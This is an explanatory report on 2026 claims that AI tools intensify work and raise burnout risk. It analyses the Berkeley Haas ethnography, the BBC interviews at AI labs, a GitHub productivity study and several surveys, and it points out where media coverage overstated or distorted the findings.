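# AI tools, heavier workloads and burnout risk: the findings reported in August 2026

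## What was reported in August 2026, and where the claims came from

In August 2026, news outlets in Europe, Israel, China and the United States reported that artificial intelligence (AI) tools were adding to people's work instead of freeing their time, and some warned of burnout. The tools include chatbots and coding assistants, which draft text, write software or analyse documents on request, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own and report back. Most of the coverage drew on an eight-month study of one American technology company by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's Haas School of Business, and a BBC investigation into working hours at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

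The claim that AI tools lead to burnout combines several smaller claims: that workers with AI tools take on more tasks, that they rest less and perhaps work longer, that they spend part of the time they save supervising the tools, and that the strain ends in burnout. Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. For example, someone can finish twice as many tasks without working longer hours, or work long weeks for years without burning out.

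### How the story travelled

On 1 August, Jacobs (2026) reported in *AI skulle spara tid* ("AI was going to save time"), an article for the Swedish business site Dagens PS, that Berkeley researchers had followed about 200 employees for eight months and had seen them take on more tasks instead of working less. Jacobs cited the researchers' article in the management magazine *Harvard Business Review* and a report on the study in the Norwegian online newspaper Nettavisen. Jacobs also included two personal accounts and an expert opinion. Ky Decker, an American software developer, had described quitting under productivity demands that came with AI. Anine Aarvold Harto, a systems developer, had told the Norwegian daily Dagens Næringsliv that when a two-day task shrinks to two hours, the rest of the time goes into producing more. Researchers at the Norwegian School of Economics thought that many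 organisations underrate the risk of stress. The findings on how AI affects workload come only from the Berkeley study.

The BBC published its investigation on 10 August, and other outlets summarised it within hours. In China, the headline of 凤凰网's *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026) contrasted the promise of a four-day week with employees' 90-hour weeks. In Poland, the headline of Geekweek Interia's *Miał być 4-dniowy tydzień pracy. Tymczasem twórcy AI ślęczą w weekendy* (2026) contrasted the same promise with AI developers' weekend work. On the Israeli news site Srugim, לוי (2026) reported in *'הרבה יותר עבודה מבעבר'* ("Much more work than before") that employees had to take on more tasks at a faster pace and sometimes worked up to 90 hours a week, while layoffs spread in the technology sector.

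The next day, Jucan (2026) contrasted executives' promises with employees' accounts for Romanian readers in *Directorii companiilor tech spun că AI înseamnă mai puțină muncă pentru toți*. In Sweden, Andersen (2026) covered both the BBC interviews and the Berkeley study in *AI skulle ge mer fritid* ("AI was going to give more leisure"), an article for the site Realtid. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) described the interviews at length in English.

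The most widely repeated figure was a 90-hour work week, sometimes without the conditions attached to it. Realtid's headline applies the figure to "tech people" in general. Further down in the article, Andersen ties it to sprints, periods of intense work before a company releases a product or feature. TechSpot also limits it to major development pushes, which some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described.

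A second figure seems to have been shifted from one person to OpenAI employees in general. Dellinger (2026), in *If AI Helps People Work Less, Why Are AI Lab Employees Working*, wrote for the technology site Gizmodo that OpenAI employees reported 50 to 60 hours a week as standard. TechSpot and 凤凰网 attributed those hours to a person who had left OpenAI and was describing a later job at another AI startup; the same person had worked at least 70 hours a week at OpenAI. Two days after the Gizmodo article, InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники ШІ-компаній працюють до 90 годин на тиждень* (2026) told Ukrainian readers that 50 to 60 hours was the usual load at OpenAI. It named Gizmodo in its text and the Ukrainian site NV as its immediate source, so its readers were three retellings away from the BBC's interviews.

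### What was new, and who did the study

The BBC interviews were new in August, but the Berkeley study, which Jacobs presented as new research, was half a year old. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (Willison, 2026), a post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, linked to the *Harvard Business Review* article on 9 February. Willison names its authors as Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye and says it reports initial findings from a study that ran from April to December 2025. A day later, *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect it was supposed* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), in the business magazine *Fortune*, covered it as research still in progress. The August reports of the study therefore described employees who had been working with the AI tools of 2025.

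Long hours at AI companies had also been reported before. In August 2025, Orosz (2025) wrote in *The Pulse #142*, a newsletter for software engineers, that weeks of more than 80 hours were becoming the norm at AI startups. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report on researchers at the large AI laboratories who compared their situation to being at war. Both pieces connect the hours with a boom and a race between companies, and Dellinger and TechSpot also name that race as part of the cause in 2026. The 90-hour weeks are therefore limited evidence about AI tools, because the people who worked them were building AI under competitive pressure that might have produced similar weeks with older tools. The Berkeley researchers studied people who used AI in their ordinary jobs, which is much closer to the situation of most readers. An article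 that joins the two, as Andersen's does, can leave the impression that using AI leads to a 90-hour week, which neither source supports.

Some outlets also credited the study to the wrong university. Dellinger attributed it to "Harvard Business School", but the article links to Ranganathan and Ye's piece in *Harvard Business Review*, which publishes work by researchers from many institutions. Ranganathan and Ye work at Berkeley. InternetUA repeated the error. Anyone who read both Gizmodo and Realtid could easily have mistaken this one study for two that agreed, one from Harvard and one from Berkeley.

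Descriptions of the study's size also varied. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 40 in-depth interviews at a firm of 200 people. Jacobs writes that the researchers followed about 200 employees, and Andersen writes that they followed "hundreds" of technology workers. Andersen's wording suggests a broad survey of the industry, which the researchers did not carry out.

### The shorter week that did not arrive

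The August reports were striking because they contradicted an old expectation that technology would shorten the working week. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology and rising productivity would let future generations work no more than 15 hours a week. Fortune (2026) compares his forecast with the average American working week, which fell from 38 hours in 1950 to 34 hours now, a period in which the personal computer and the internet arrived.

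Technology executives have made the same forecast for AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates expected a two-day week in less than a decade, Eric Yuan of the video-call company Zoom expected a three-day week, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said AI would "probably" lead to a four-day week. In 2026, OpenAI urged companies to try four-day weeks without cutting pay.

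Many of the August articles cite an earlier forecast by an engineering director at Google, but they disagree about its date. Andersen puts it in 2020, 凤凰网 four years before the BBC report, and TechSpot "several years ago". *IT prediction* (Aryafar, 2022), the original post on Google Cloud's website, is dated 7 December 2022, so 凤凰网 is about right and Andersen is wrong. Kamelia Aryafar was then senior engineering director for AI at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI services to businesses.

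Aryafar's headline prediction was that AI would be the main driver of a move to a four-day week. The forecast for 2025 was narrower: by then, AI would let software developers complete a week's worth of work in four days or less. Developers could work that fast and still work five days, because the employer decides what happens to the fifth. The employees' accounts from August 2026 count against the hope of a shorter week, but they do not show that the forecast of faster work failed. The Berkeley researchers reported that employees with AI got more done.

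### Workload, intensification, recovery and burnout

Much of the coverage conflates concepts that occupational researchers distinguish. Workload is the amount of work a person takes on, or an employer expects, in a given period. Work intensification means more effort, speed or simultaneous tasks per hour, whether or not total hours rise. *How Work Intensification Relates to Organization-Level Safety Performance* lists its signs as more tasks within one working day, a faster pace, several tasks at once and less idle time. It distinguishes intensification, which is a rise in workload over time, from the time pressure of a single busy moment. Aryafar's post advertises a Google product that helps call centres handle up to 28% more conversations concurrently, and presents this as good for staff wellbeing. By the definition above, this is intensification if each employee ends up with more conversations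 at once.

*Development of well-being after moving to telework* uses a researcher named Green's distinction between the time people spend at work and how intensely they work during that time. The BBC's interviewees spoke mostly about time, including weekend work, late nights and weeks of 70 or 90 hours. The Berkeley findings, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports them, are more about intensity, with more tasks, more switching between them and fewer pauses. Green lists technological change as one cause of intensification, along with incentive pay, weaker trade unions, job insecurity and management that encourages employees to identify with the organisation. A technology company in 2025 could have had several of these at once, so AI tools may not be the only cause of a rise in intensity that followed their arrival.

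Recovery is the return of energy and attention during breaks, evenings and days off. It matters because the strain of effort accumulates. *Essential…but also vulnerable*, a study of Spanish cargo drivers during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes how this strain can lead to exhaustion, loss of motivation and stress-related disease when people don't recover enough.

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines burnout in the eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), the catalogue that health services use to record illnesses and other reasons for seeking care. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) describes it as a syndrome that results from chronic stress at work that has not been managed successfully. It has three dimensions: exhaustion; mental distance from the job, or negative or cynical feelings about it; and reduced effectiveness at work. WHO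 classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the term only to working life.

In everyday use, "burnout" has a looser meaning than in the ICD-11. *AI-burnout* (Jansdotter, 2026), published by Dagens PS on 13 August, uses "AI burnout" for the mental tiredness of people who use too many AI tools at work or use them in the wrong way. A person can be tired in that sense after one bad week, but the ICD-11 definition requires chronic stress, and tiredness is only part of one of its three dimensions.

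Researchers often use the job demands-resources model, which goes back to *The job demands-resources model of burnout* (2001), to explain how heavy work can lead to burnout. The model divides working conditions into demands and resources. Demands, such as workload and interruptions, require sustained physical or mental effort. Resources, such as autonomy, feedback and support from colleagues, help people reach their goals at work, make demands less draining or help people grow, according to the definition quoted in *A longitudinal path analysis of the reciprocal and cyclical relationships*. The 2001 paper tested the model on 374 people in human services, industry and transport, using workers' own reports and observers' ratings of their working conditions. High demands were associated mainly with exhaustion, and a lack of resources mainly with disengagement from the job. People meet high demands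 with extra effort, which tires them. *Experiences of academic and professional burn-out in medical students and residents*, a Belgian survey, describes burnout as the eventual result if they cannot recover by taking a break or turning their minds to something else.

Under the model, AI does not necessarily push people towards burnout. A tool that takes over a tedious task lowers a demand, and one that helps an employee learn a skill works as a resource. The same tool raises demands if it brings more tasks and interruptions. *Job demands-resources theory* (Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel, 2023) contrasts burnout with work engagement, a state of vigour, dedication and absorption. Yet an employee may be so engaged that they spend the lunch break writing instructions to a chatbot instead of resting.

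A risk of burnout is therefore different from measured burnout. Higher demands and lost breaks are risk factors, which under the model give reason to expect more burnout if they persist. In *Job Demands–Resources theory and self-regulation*, Bakker and de Vries (2020) argue that how acute strain becomes lasting burnout needs explaining, and that earlier research had neglected the role of time in that process. In February, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote only of a risk, listing burnout among the problems that nonstop work might cause "down the line". Other coverage switched between the two. The introduction to Jacobs's article refers to a growing risk of burnout, but the photo caption describes AI as producing burned-out employees, "according to new research". An article in the trade publication ITPro describes workers who "risk burnout", but its web address includes "higher levels of burnout".

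Only a measurement of burnout could support the stronger wording. Researchers usually measure burnout with a questionnaire that scores each of its dimensions separately; the 2001 paper tested one that scores exhaustion and disengagement. To show that AI had raised burnout, they would need to compare the scores of people who use AI at work with scores from the same people before they started using it, or from similar colleagues who don't use it.

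## The eight-month Berkeley study

The Berkeley researchers studied how generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, was changing everyday work at one American technology company. They did not compare burnout scores. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the Haas School of Business, did the fieldwork, and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor there, is the co-author. Ye explained the methods and findings in an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley Haas.

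### How the researchers worked

The study was an ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among a group of people, observing and questioning them. Ye was regularly on site at the company, which the researchers have not named, and watched in real time how people structured their days, moved between tasks and used different AI tools for different work. Ye also attended meetings and joined everyday conversations to hear how employees discussed AI, took it for granted or argued about it. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, the observation took up two days a week from April to December 2025. That comes to roughly 70 days. Moth, in *A Study Watched 200 Workers Use AI for Eight Months*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, adds that the researchers tracked internal communications. Ye did not mention this to Counts.

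Ye also conducted more than 40 semi-structured interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations, working from a list of topics but following up on whatever they raised. Ye asked them to describe their workflows and what had changed since AI arrived, including what they now attempted that they would not have before, how they divided their time and how they felt at the end of the day. If nobody was interviewed twice, Ye interviewed about a fifth of the staff.

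The company gave employees broad access to generative AI through subscriptions but did not require them to use it. According to the business newsletter Tech Brew (2026), the company left staff to work out what to do with the subscriptions. Ye and Ranganathan wrote that employees worked faster, took on more and extended their work into more of the day, "often without being asked to do so". Direct orders from managers therefore cannot explain all of the extra work, though they may explain some.

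The researchers had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces or increases work. Ye told Counts that a pattern in how much effort people put in emerged during the observation, and that it did not fit the usual story about AI at work. Starting without a fixed hypothesis reduces the risk of bias, since a researcher who expects overload is more likely to notice it. But a hypothesis based on a set of observations will naturally fit them, so testing it requires new data from another company or a later period.

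Some of the interview questions may also have favoured the pattern. Asking people what they now attempt that they did not attempt before brings out added tasks. Finding out what work AI removed would take a matching question about tasks they had dropped. Ye gave Counts only examples of the questions, so the interviewers may have asked that too.

Ye and Ranganathan call the pattern intensification and describe three forms of it. Employees took on work that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts (instructions to an AI tool) during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled moments that used to be pauses. They also worked on several tasks at once, for example reviewing code while one or more AI agents ran in the background.

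### Momentum in the moment, strain in hindsight

Ye was most surprised by the contrast between how employees described their work from moment to moment and how they described it overall. When they talked about prompting, iterating and experimenting, they spoke of momentum and of feeling able to do more than before. When they reflected on their work more broadly, Ye said, "a different tone sometimes emerged", and they described feeling busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect fully. Ye interprets this to mean that intensification can feel good in short bursts, while its cumulative effect creates strain.

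Other accounts of the study contain similar remarks. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an employee who had expected to save time with AI and work less, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more". Isarta reports that several participants felt more productive but not less busy, and that some felt busier than before. ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it* includes a passage in which Ranganathan and Ye write that "many workers" noticed more pressure than before they used AI. The words "sometimes", "several" and "many" make it hard to tell whether strain was typical at the company or limited to a sizeable minority.

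In a *Financial Times* column, *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, Harford (2026) sums up the contrast by reversing the novelist Douglas Adams's joke that the hours are good but most of the minutes are lousy. For these technology workers, Harford writes, "the minutes are amazing but the hours are terrible". Ye's own description is milder, since people can feel busy and stretched and still like their jobs, and Ye did not report that employees found their hours terrible.

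The contrast matters when a company is judging whether an AI tool is good for its staff. Employees asked just after using the tool will probably describe the momentum, but they might answer differently at the end of the week. The contrast may also help explain how the workload grew without orders from managers. According to Isarta, the researchers wrote that employees often found doing more rewarding in itself. If each extra task is pleasant to begin, people have little reason to refuse it and may notice the total only later.

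Ye's idea of accumulating strain fits the research on recovery, but there are other possible explanations. People may sound more cheerful when they describe a new tool than when an interviewer asks how they feel at the end of the day. The two moods may also have been strongest in different people, although Ye's wording suggests that the same employees expressed both. Researchers could test these explanations by asking the same people short questions several times a day, and again at the end of each week, for months.

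### What one company can show

Ethnography is well suited to showing how a process unfolds and how people understand it. At this company, product managers began to write code with AI, and software engineers then spent more time reviewing their colleagues' work. Records of working time might have shown that the engineers were busier, but not that the product managers' coding was the reason. An observer can also notice work that people do not count as work. Isarta reports that employees rarely thought of the small tasks they slipped into breaks as extra work, so a questionnaire about working hours could easily have missed them.

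The design is much weaker for determining whether AI caused the heavier workload. The researchers had no comparison group, such as a similar company or department without the tools, to indicate how the same people would have worked in 2025 without AI. A product launch, a hiring freeze or worry about layoffs could have made work heavier in the same months, and because the company is anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether any of these happened. Ye also asked employees what had changed since AI arrived, so at least part of the comparison with earlier times relies on their memory.

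Because employees chose whether to use AI, those who used it most may have been the ones who would have taken on extra work anyway. This would be a selection effect, in which an observer can mistake a difference that existed before people used AI for a result of using it. The company may also be unusual, since it paid for AI subscriptions for its staff and let a researcher watch employees for eight months.

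These objections are weaker against narrower claims. If a designer who could not program starts producing code with an AI tool, the tool is the obvious explanation. The study is therefore good evidence that AI made particular extra tasks possible, but weaker evidence that AI increased the total amount of work at the company.

The study also does not establish how many hours AI added. Ye did not give Counts a figure, and the researchers' statement that work extended into "more hours of the day" is ambiguous. ITPro took it to mean longer hours, but it could also describe someone who sends two prompts after dinner and otherwise works as before. That person's working day would end hours later but include only a few more minutes of work.

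Researchers with digital records from many companies can better estimate what AI tools cause and how large the effects are. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, including coding activity and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in firms that have adopted a tool and subtracts the change over the same period in firms that have not yet done so. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as an industry slump, but assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Chen and Stratton found that time spent on code review rose with AI agents, which is consistent with the extra reviewing at the company Ye observed.

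Scott Counts (2026), in *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace*, applied the same method to activity in Microsoft's office software at several large international companies. The analysis covered people who used the AI system more than 100 times in the 20 weeks after they adopted it. Their actions in programs for producing content, such as Word, rose by 21.2% and their communication actions by 7.1%, although they read and organised email less. The increase is consistent with intensification, but a count of actions doesn't show whether people's days became more strenuous or more efficient. Choosing people by how much they used the tool also brings back some of the selection problem.

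Newport's *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?* describes an analysis of 164,000 workers at more than 1,000 employers by ActivTrak, a company that sells workplace productivity software. It tracked individual AI users for 180 days before and after they started using the tools, so its baseline does not depend on memory. A later ActivTrak analysis compared 9,140 AI users and non-users at 467 companies. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) points out that this comparison cannot show that AI lengthens the working day, because people who already work long days may be more likely to adopt AI. Activity records also leave out how the work felt to the people doing it, which is the subject of Ye's most interesting finding.

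### How far the findings reach

A study of one company cannot show how common the pattern is elsewhere, and there is reason to expect it to vary. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in one software organisation, cites two examples from other kinds of work. When 5,172 customer-support agents received an AI assistant, the effect on their productivity varied with experience and skill. Engineers who design integrated circuits, and others in high-precision work, were most concerned about accuracy and control over the context in which the tools operate. Employees who have to distrust the output may be slower to take on unfamiliar tasks with AI.

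Parts of the pattern also appear elsewhere. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a review of how people in 18 professions have changed their own work in response to generative AI, found that they had transformed their tasks and that overseeing the AI had become an additional burden. A review like this can show that something happens in many occupations, but not what share of workers it affects.

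*Working with AI* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude. With little more than one interview per company, the study is broader than Ye's fieldwork but less detailed. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Ye and Ranganathan likewise wrote that employees absorbed work that might earlier have justified additional staff. But Anthropic interviewed its own customers, who are more likely than other companies to have found AI useful.

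Researchers who rely on interviews often limit their claims explicitly. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* presents its results as a description of one organisation. *Beyond Replacement or Augmentation* (2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people in creative agencies, states that its insights "do not declare some generalized truth". Ye was similarly careful with Counts, speaking mostly of what the findings suggest and what can happen. The *Harvard Business Review* article has a more sweeping title, *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. In the text, as ITPro quotes it, the researchers write in the past tense that AI tools "didn't reduce work, they consistently intensified it". That sentence is about the company they studied, but anyone who reads only the title could take the finding for a general law.

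### What the coverage got wrong

The company had about 200 employees, and one person on site two days a week could not have followed them all individually. Jacobs, ITPro and Willison nevertheless gave the impression that the researchers had tracked 200 people. ITPro wrote that the researchers "followed the working habits of 200 workers", and Willison called it a study of 200 employees. Futurism's *Work It Out* more accurately describes the researchers as monitoring a company with 200 employees. The other descriptions make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a reader who imagines 200 individual records will take the findings for averages across them.

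Reports that AI had already raised burnout at the company also go beyond the evidence. Ye's description of the methods mentions no burnout questionnaire, and the word "burnout" does not appear in the interview with Counts. Ye spoke of strain, and warned that constant switching and reduced recovery can impair judgment and increase errors over time.

Accounts of the *Harvard Business Review* article differ in how confidently they predict burnout. Tech Brew says the initial surge in productivity can lead to burnout in the long run. Jacobs says the researchers warned that companies risk becoming "factories for burnout" if they introduce AI without adjusting workloads. Harford goes further and describes the workers as "hurtling towards burnout".

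### Unfinished research and its critics

Ye and Ranganathan described their research as in progress in February 2026, and they do not appear to have released a full paper by early December. A full paper would normally explain how they chose the interviewees, how they sorted their notes and transcripts into the three forms of intensification, and how many people reported each form. It should also discuss cases that did not fit, such as employees who used AI heavily and went home earlier. A few such cases would help show what protected those people, but many would weaken the main finding.

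There also seems to be no detailed criticism of the methods so far. Harford mentions the unkind view that ethnographic business research is the worst kind of both business research and ethnography, but admits to a soft spot for it. Harford then asks whether everyone else can expect the same experience as these workers. Evidence from one company is not enough to answer that, so Harford turns to economic theory and the history of office technology.

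Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* raises the possibility that the employees' sense of greater productivity was an illusion. It cites an anonymous worker at the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, who was not convinced that generative AI was productive after counting the proofreading, troubleshooting and "general babysitting" it needs. One anonymous account from a different company is weak evidence, but the doubt is reasonable because feeling productive is not a measure of output. Ranganathan and Ye do not appear to have replied to it publicly. Their finding that work intensified does not depend on whether output rose, since people can work harder without producing more.

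## How workers come to take on more tasks

Ranganathan and Ye call the first form of intensification they describe "task expansion", in which employees take on work beyond their existing jobs. At the company Ye observed, designers and product managers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering work. According to *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the American Association for Physician Leadership's reprint of Ranganathan and Ye's magazine article, this happened mostly through small experiments that added up.

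### From experiment to regular duty

Without AI, a designer who wants to change how a web page responds to a click sends a request to an engineer and waits, because learning to program isn't worth the time for one change. With an AI tool, the designer describes the change in ordinary language and gets code within minutes. If the code fails, the designer can paste in the error message and ask for a correction. Employees at the company called this "just trying things", and they liked getting immediate feedback and depending less on other people. Because an attempt took so little effort, they also tried work they would previously have outsourced, put off or avoided.

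If the result is good enough to use, the designer is the obvious person to ask when it breaks or needs updating, and colleagues know whom to approach next time. Ranganathan and Ye write that the experiments added up to a meaningful widening of people's jobs, but they do not say how many became regular duties. The shift to regular duties matters most for workload, because an experiment may take an afternoon, while a program that other people rely on needs maintenance for as long as they use it.

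Anthropic's interviews at client companies include similar cases from other industries. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, mentions a former airport operations manager who built software to track vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, with no programming experience, built a program to monitor filtration rates. The inspector learned only from Claude that the programming language was called Python. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard but decided against it after doing the calculations.

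*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) summarises a more general economic theory of why the boundaries of jobs move. The theory treats a job as a bundle of tasks whose limits depend on a trade-off between skill and coordination. Specialists do their own tasks better, but they have to explain to each other what they need. AI narrows the gap in skill, so making a small change can become easier for a designer than handing it over to an engineer, even if the engineer would still do it better. The economist Gans has shown that AI can regroup tasks without fully automating any of them, because it changes how much effort it takes to pass on context. By the same logic, AI could make some jobs narrower, for example if it wrote briefings good enough to make handovers easy.

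People also differ in how far they let their jobs expand. *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (2026) describes people in bridge employment, meaning jobs between a main career and full retirement. Those who had moved into a new field tended to keep experimenting, giving tasks to AI and comparing the output with what they knew, while those whose new job resembled their old one distinguished more firmly between their own expertise and what they would delegate.

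### Extra work for specialists

Engineers at the company the Berkeley researchers studied had to handle much of what their colleagues produced. They reviewed code, coached people who were "vibe-coding" (producing software by describing it to an AI tool), and finished pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that others had left incomplete. Requests for help often came through chat threads or a quick visit to an engineer's desk, so managers could easily overlook this work when planning the engineers' time.

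A non-specialist can check whether a button works, but may not notice that the code behind it is insecure or will fail when thousands of people use it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* notes that AI tends to improve performance on tasks within its capabilities and can reduce accuracy on others. Beginners are poorly equipped to tell which kind of task they have. Someone who did not write the code then has to work out what it was meant to do and fix it.

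Specialists elsewhere have similar complaints. According to Scientific American, some open-source projects, where anyone can propose code changes, have reported more low-quality submissions made with AI, which take up their core developers' time. Huxiu describes heavy AI users who gave their IT teams seven-page, AI-generated instructions.

Task expansion could also reduce specialists' work, since designers who make small changes themselves no longer need to ask an engineer. Ranganathan and Ye do not report whether such requests fell, so it is unclear whether the engineers' total workload grew by as much as the extra coaching and repairs suggest.

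### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the largest study of what happens when AI speeds up one stage of a job, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) analysed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They distinguished three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; supervised agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which complete an assigned task on their own.

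The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who had not, and used the second developer's records from exactly a year earlier. Records from the same year would have been less reliable, because many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately. The researchers compared activity before adoption with activity 21 to 30 weeks after it. To check whether people adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, they repeated the analysis for two products without AI. One had no lasting effect, and the other raised activity by about 23%, far less than the AI agents did.

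The effects were much smaller for measures close to the finished product than for lines of code, although they did not fall from each measure to the next. The table shows Demirer and colleagues' estimates for five measures of output. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
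|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects contributed to | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

The study's best-known figures are a rise of up to 180% in coding activity, measured in commits, and of only 30% in releases. Each figure adds up separate estimates for different tools, and these come from different people, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The releases estimate is also less certain because it covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption. For Anthropic's Claude Code, that was 2,800 of more than 17,000 adopters. Releases rose by 29% in that group, but hardly at all among users of GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex.

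Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model in which each stage of production combines material from the stage before with human effort. If the amount of material is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the incoming material, and σ measures how easily more material can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula gives 1.54 times as many edited files, close to the measured 1.51. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only about 59%, because people still have to check the code and fit it together.

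This does not show that developers had more work, because the data contain no working hours and the calculation assumes that human effort at the later stages stays constant. The gap between code and releases could mean that reviewers were overloaded, but developers might also have abandoned more experiments or put more code into each release. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) concluded that AI was making developers "busier", although Demirer and colleagues did not measure how busy developers were. If hours stayed the same, 20% more releases would be a gain in productivity.

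The study also leaves out people like the Berkeley designers, because Demirer and colleagues included only developers already active on GitHub and excluded vibe-coding products aimed mainly at non-developers. Their closest measure of task expansion is the number of projects a developer contributed to, which rose by 26% with supervised agents. This suggests that developers spread their work more widely, but not that they took over other people's jobs.

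### Evidence from other occupations

Outside programming, there is less evidence that AI widens jobs. Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) draws on a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI at work. Interviewers asked workers whether technology had removed some of their tasks and whether it had created new ones. AI users were 10 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report new tasks, but also 13 points more likely to report losing tasks.

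People in jobs that are already changing may be more likely to take up AI, which could explain a link between AI use and changes in tasks. To test for this, Henseke predicted AI use in each occupation and country from how well AI suits the occupation's tasks and how common AI is in the country. Henseke found no detectable effect of this predicted AI use on the loss or creation of tasks. But most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, before agents that could carry out a whole unfamiliar task were widely used.

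Henseke also cites an experiment in which access to Microsoft's Copilot cut the time people spent on email but did not change the number or mix of their tasks. In Denmark, about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks because of AI, rising to 17% where employers actively promoted it. AI can even narrow a job, as in a two-year study of code completion cited in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), where developers did more core coding and less project management. Autocomplete mainly helps people with work they already do, which may be why it did not have the effect that Ye saw with more versatile tools.

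Employers can also widen jobs on purpose. The companies Anthropic interviewed said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. At Anthropic, hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise in a particular field, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). An AI company is an unusual employer, but this shift is what one would expect if jobs were becoming broader.

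### The autumn surveys

On 1 October 2026, *The real prize isn't just doing more work; it's redesigning work* (Hale, 2026) covered a report that AI was creating more work for many people. Three weeks later, *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) described a survey of more than 6,000 knowledge workers by Jabra, which makes headsets and video-conferencing equipment.

In Jabra's survey, 85% of respondents said they were doing more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, and only 35% said any part of their work had shrunk. About half spent more time on strategic planning, analysis, creative work or administration, and 40% spent more on routine tasks. Jabra concluded that AI was broadening work instead of reducing it.

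As Tilo reports them, these questions were about changes over the past year, not the effects of AI. The article does not give their exact wording. A promotion, a colleague's departure or a growing business could produce the same answers. Jabra did compare groups by AI use on one point, and found that 64% of frequent users were collaborating more than they had a year earlier, against 25% of people who used AI less. But managers and project leaders may use AI more and have more reason to collaborate. Jabra also sells meeting equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that meetings are increasingly the real work.

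Of all respondents, 85% reported doing more of something and only 35% reported doing less of anything, so at least half reported an increase and no decrease. Unless they forgot what they had stopped doing, these people were working longer or fitting more into the same hours.

### Enrichment or overload

Taking on a wider range of tasks can make a job better. The employees in the Berkeley study found their new abilities empowering, and autonomy and feedback are resources in the job demands-resources model. A designer who can test an idea the same afternoon no longer has to wait for an engineer and may learn how the software works.

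Surveys suggest that people often experience the benefits and the strain together. The consultancy BCG (2026), which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 11,749 workers and found that 67% of regular AI users thought it had improved their job satisfaction, while 41% reported a higher cognitive load. An earlier Jabra survey of more than 3,700 knowledge workers, summarised in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Frequent AI users feel more fulfilled but face rising pressure*, found that daily AI users were 34% more satisfied with their jobs but had 20% higher stress levels. Neither survey shows what AI caused. In Henseke's data, employees with a say in workplace decisions were more likely to use AI in jobs that suited it, so some of AI users' autonomy may predate the tools.

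The other benefits are also uncertain. Scientific American warns that junior developers who rely too much on AI may struggle to understand and finish the code they generate. They would then have taken on a task without learning the skill. Workers who wait less for colleagues may not spend less time coordinating with them. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, where employees use AI agents heavily, the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

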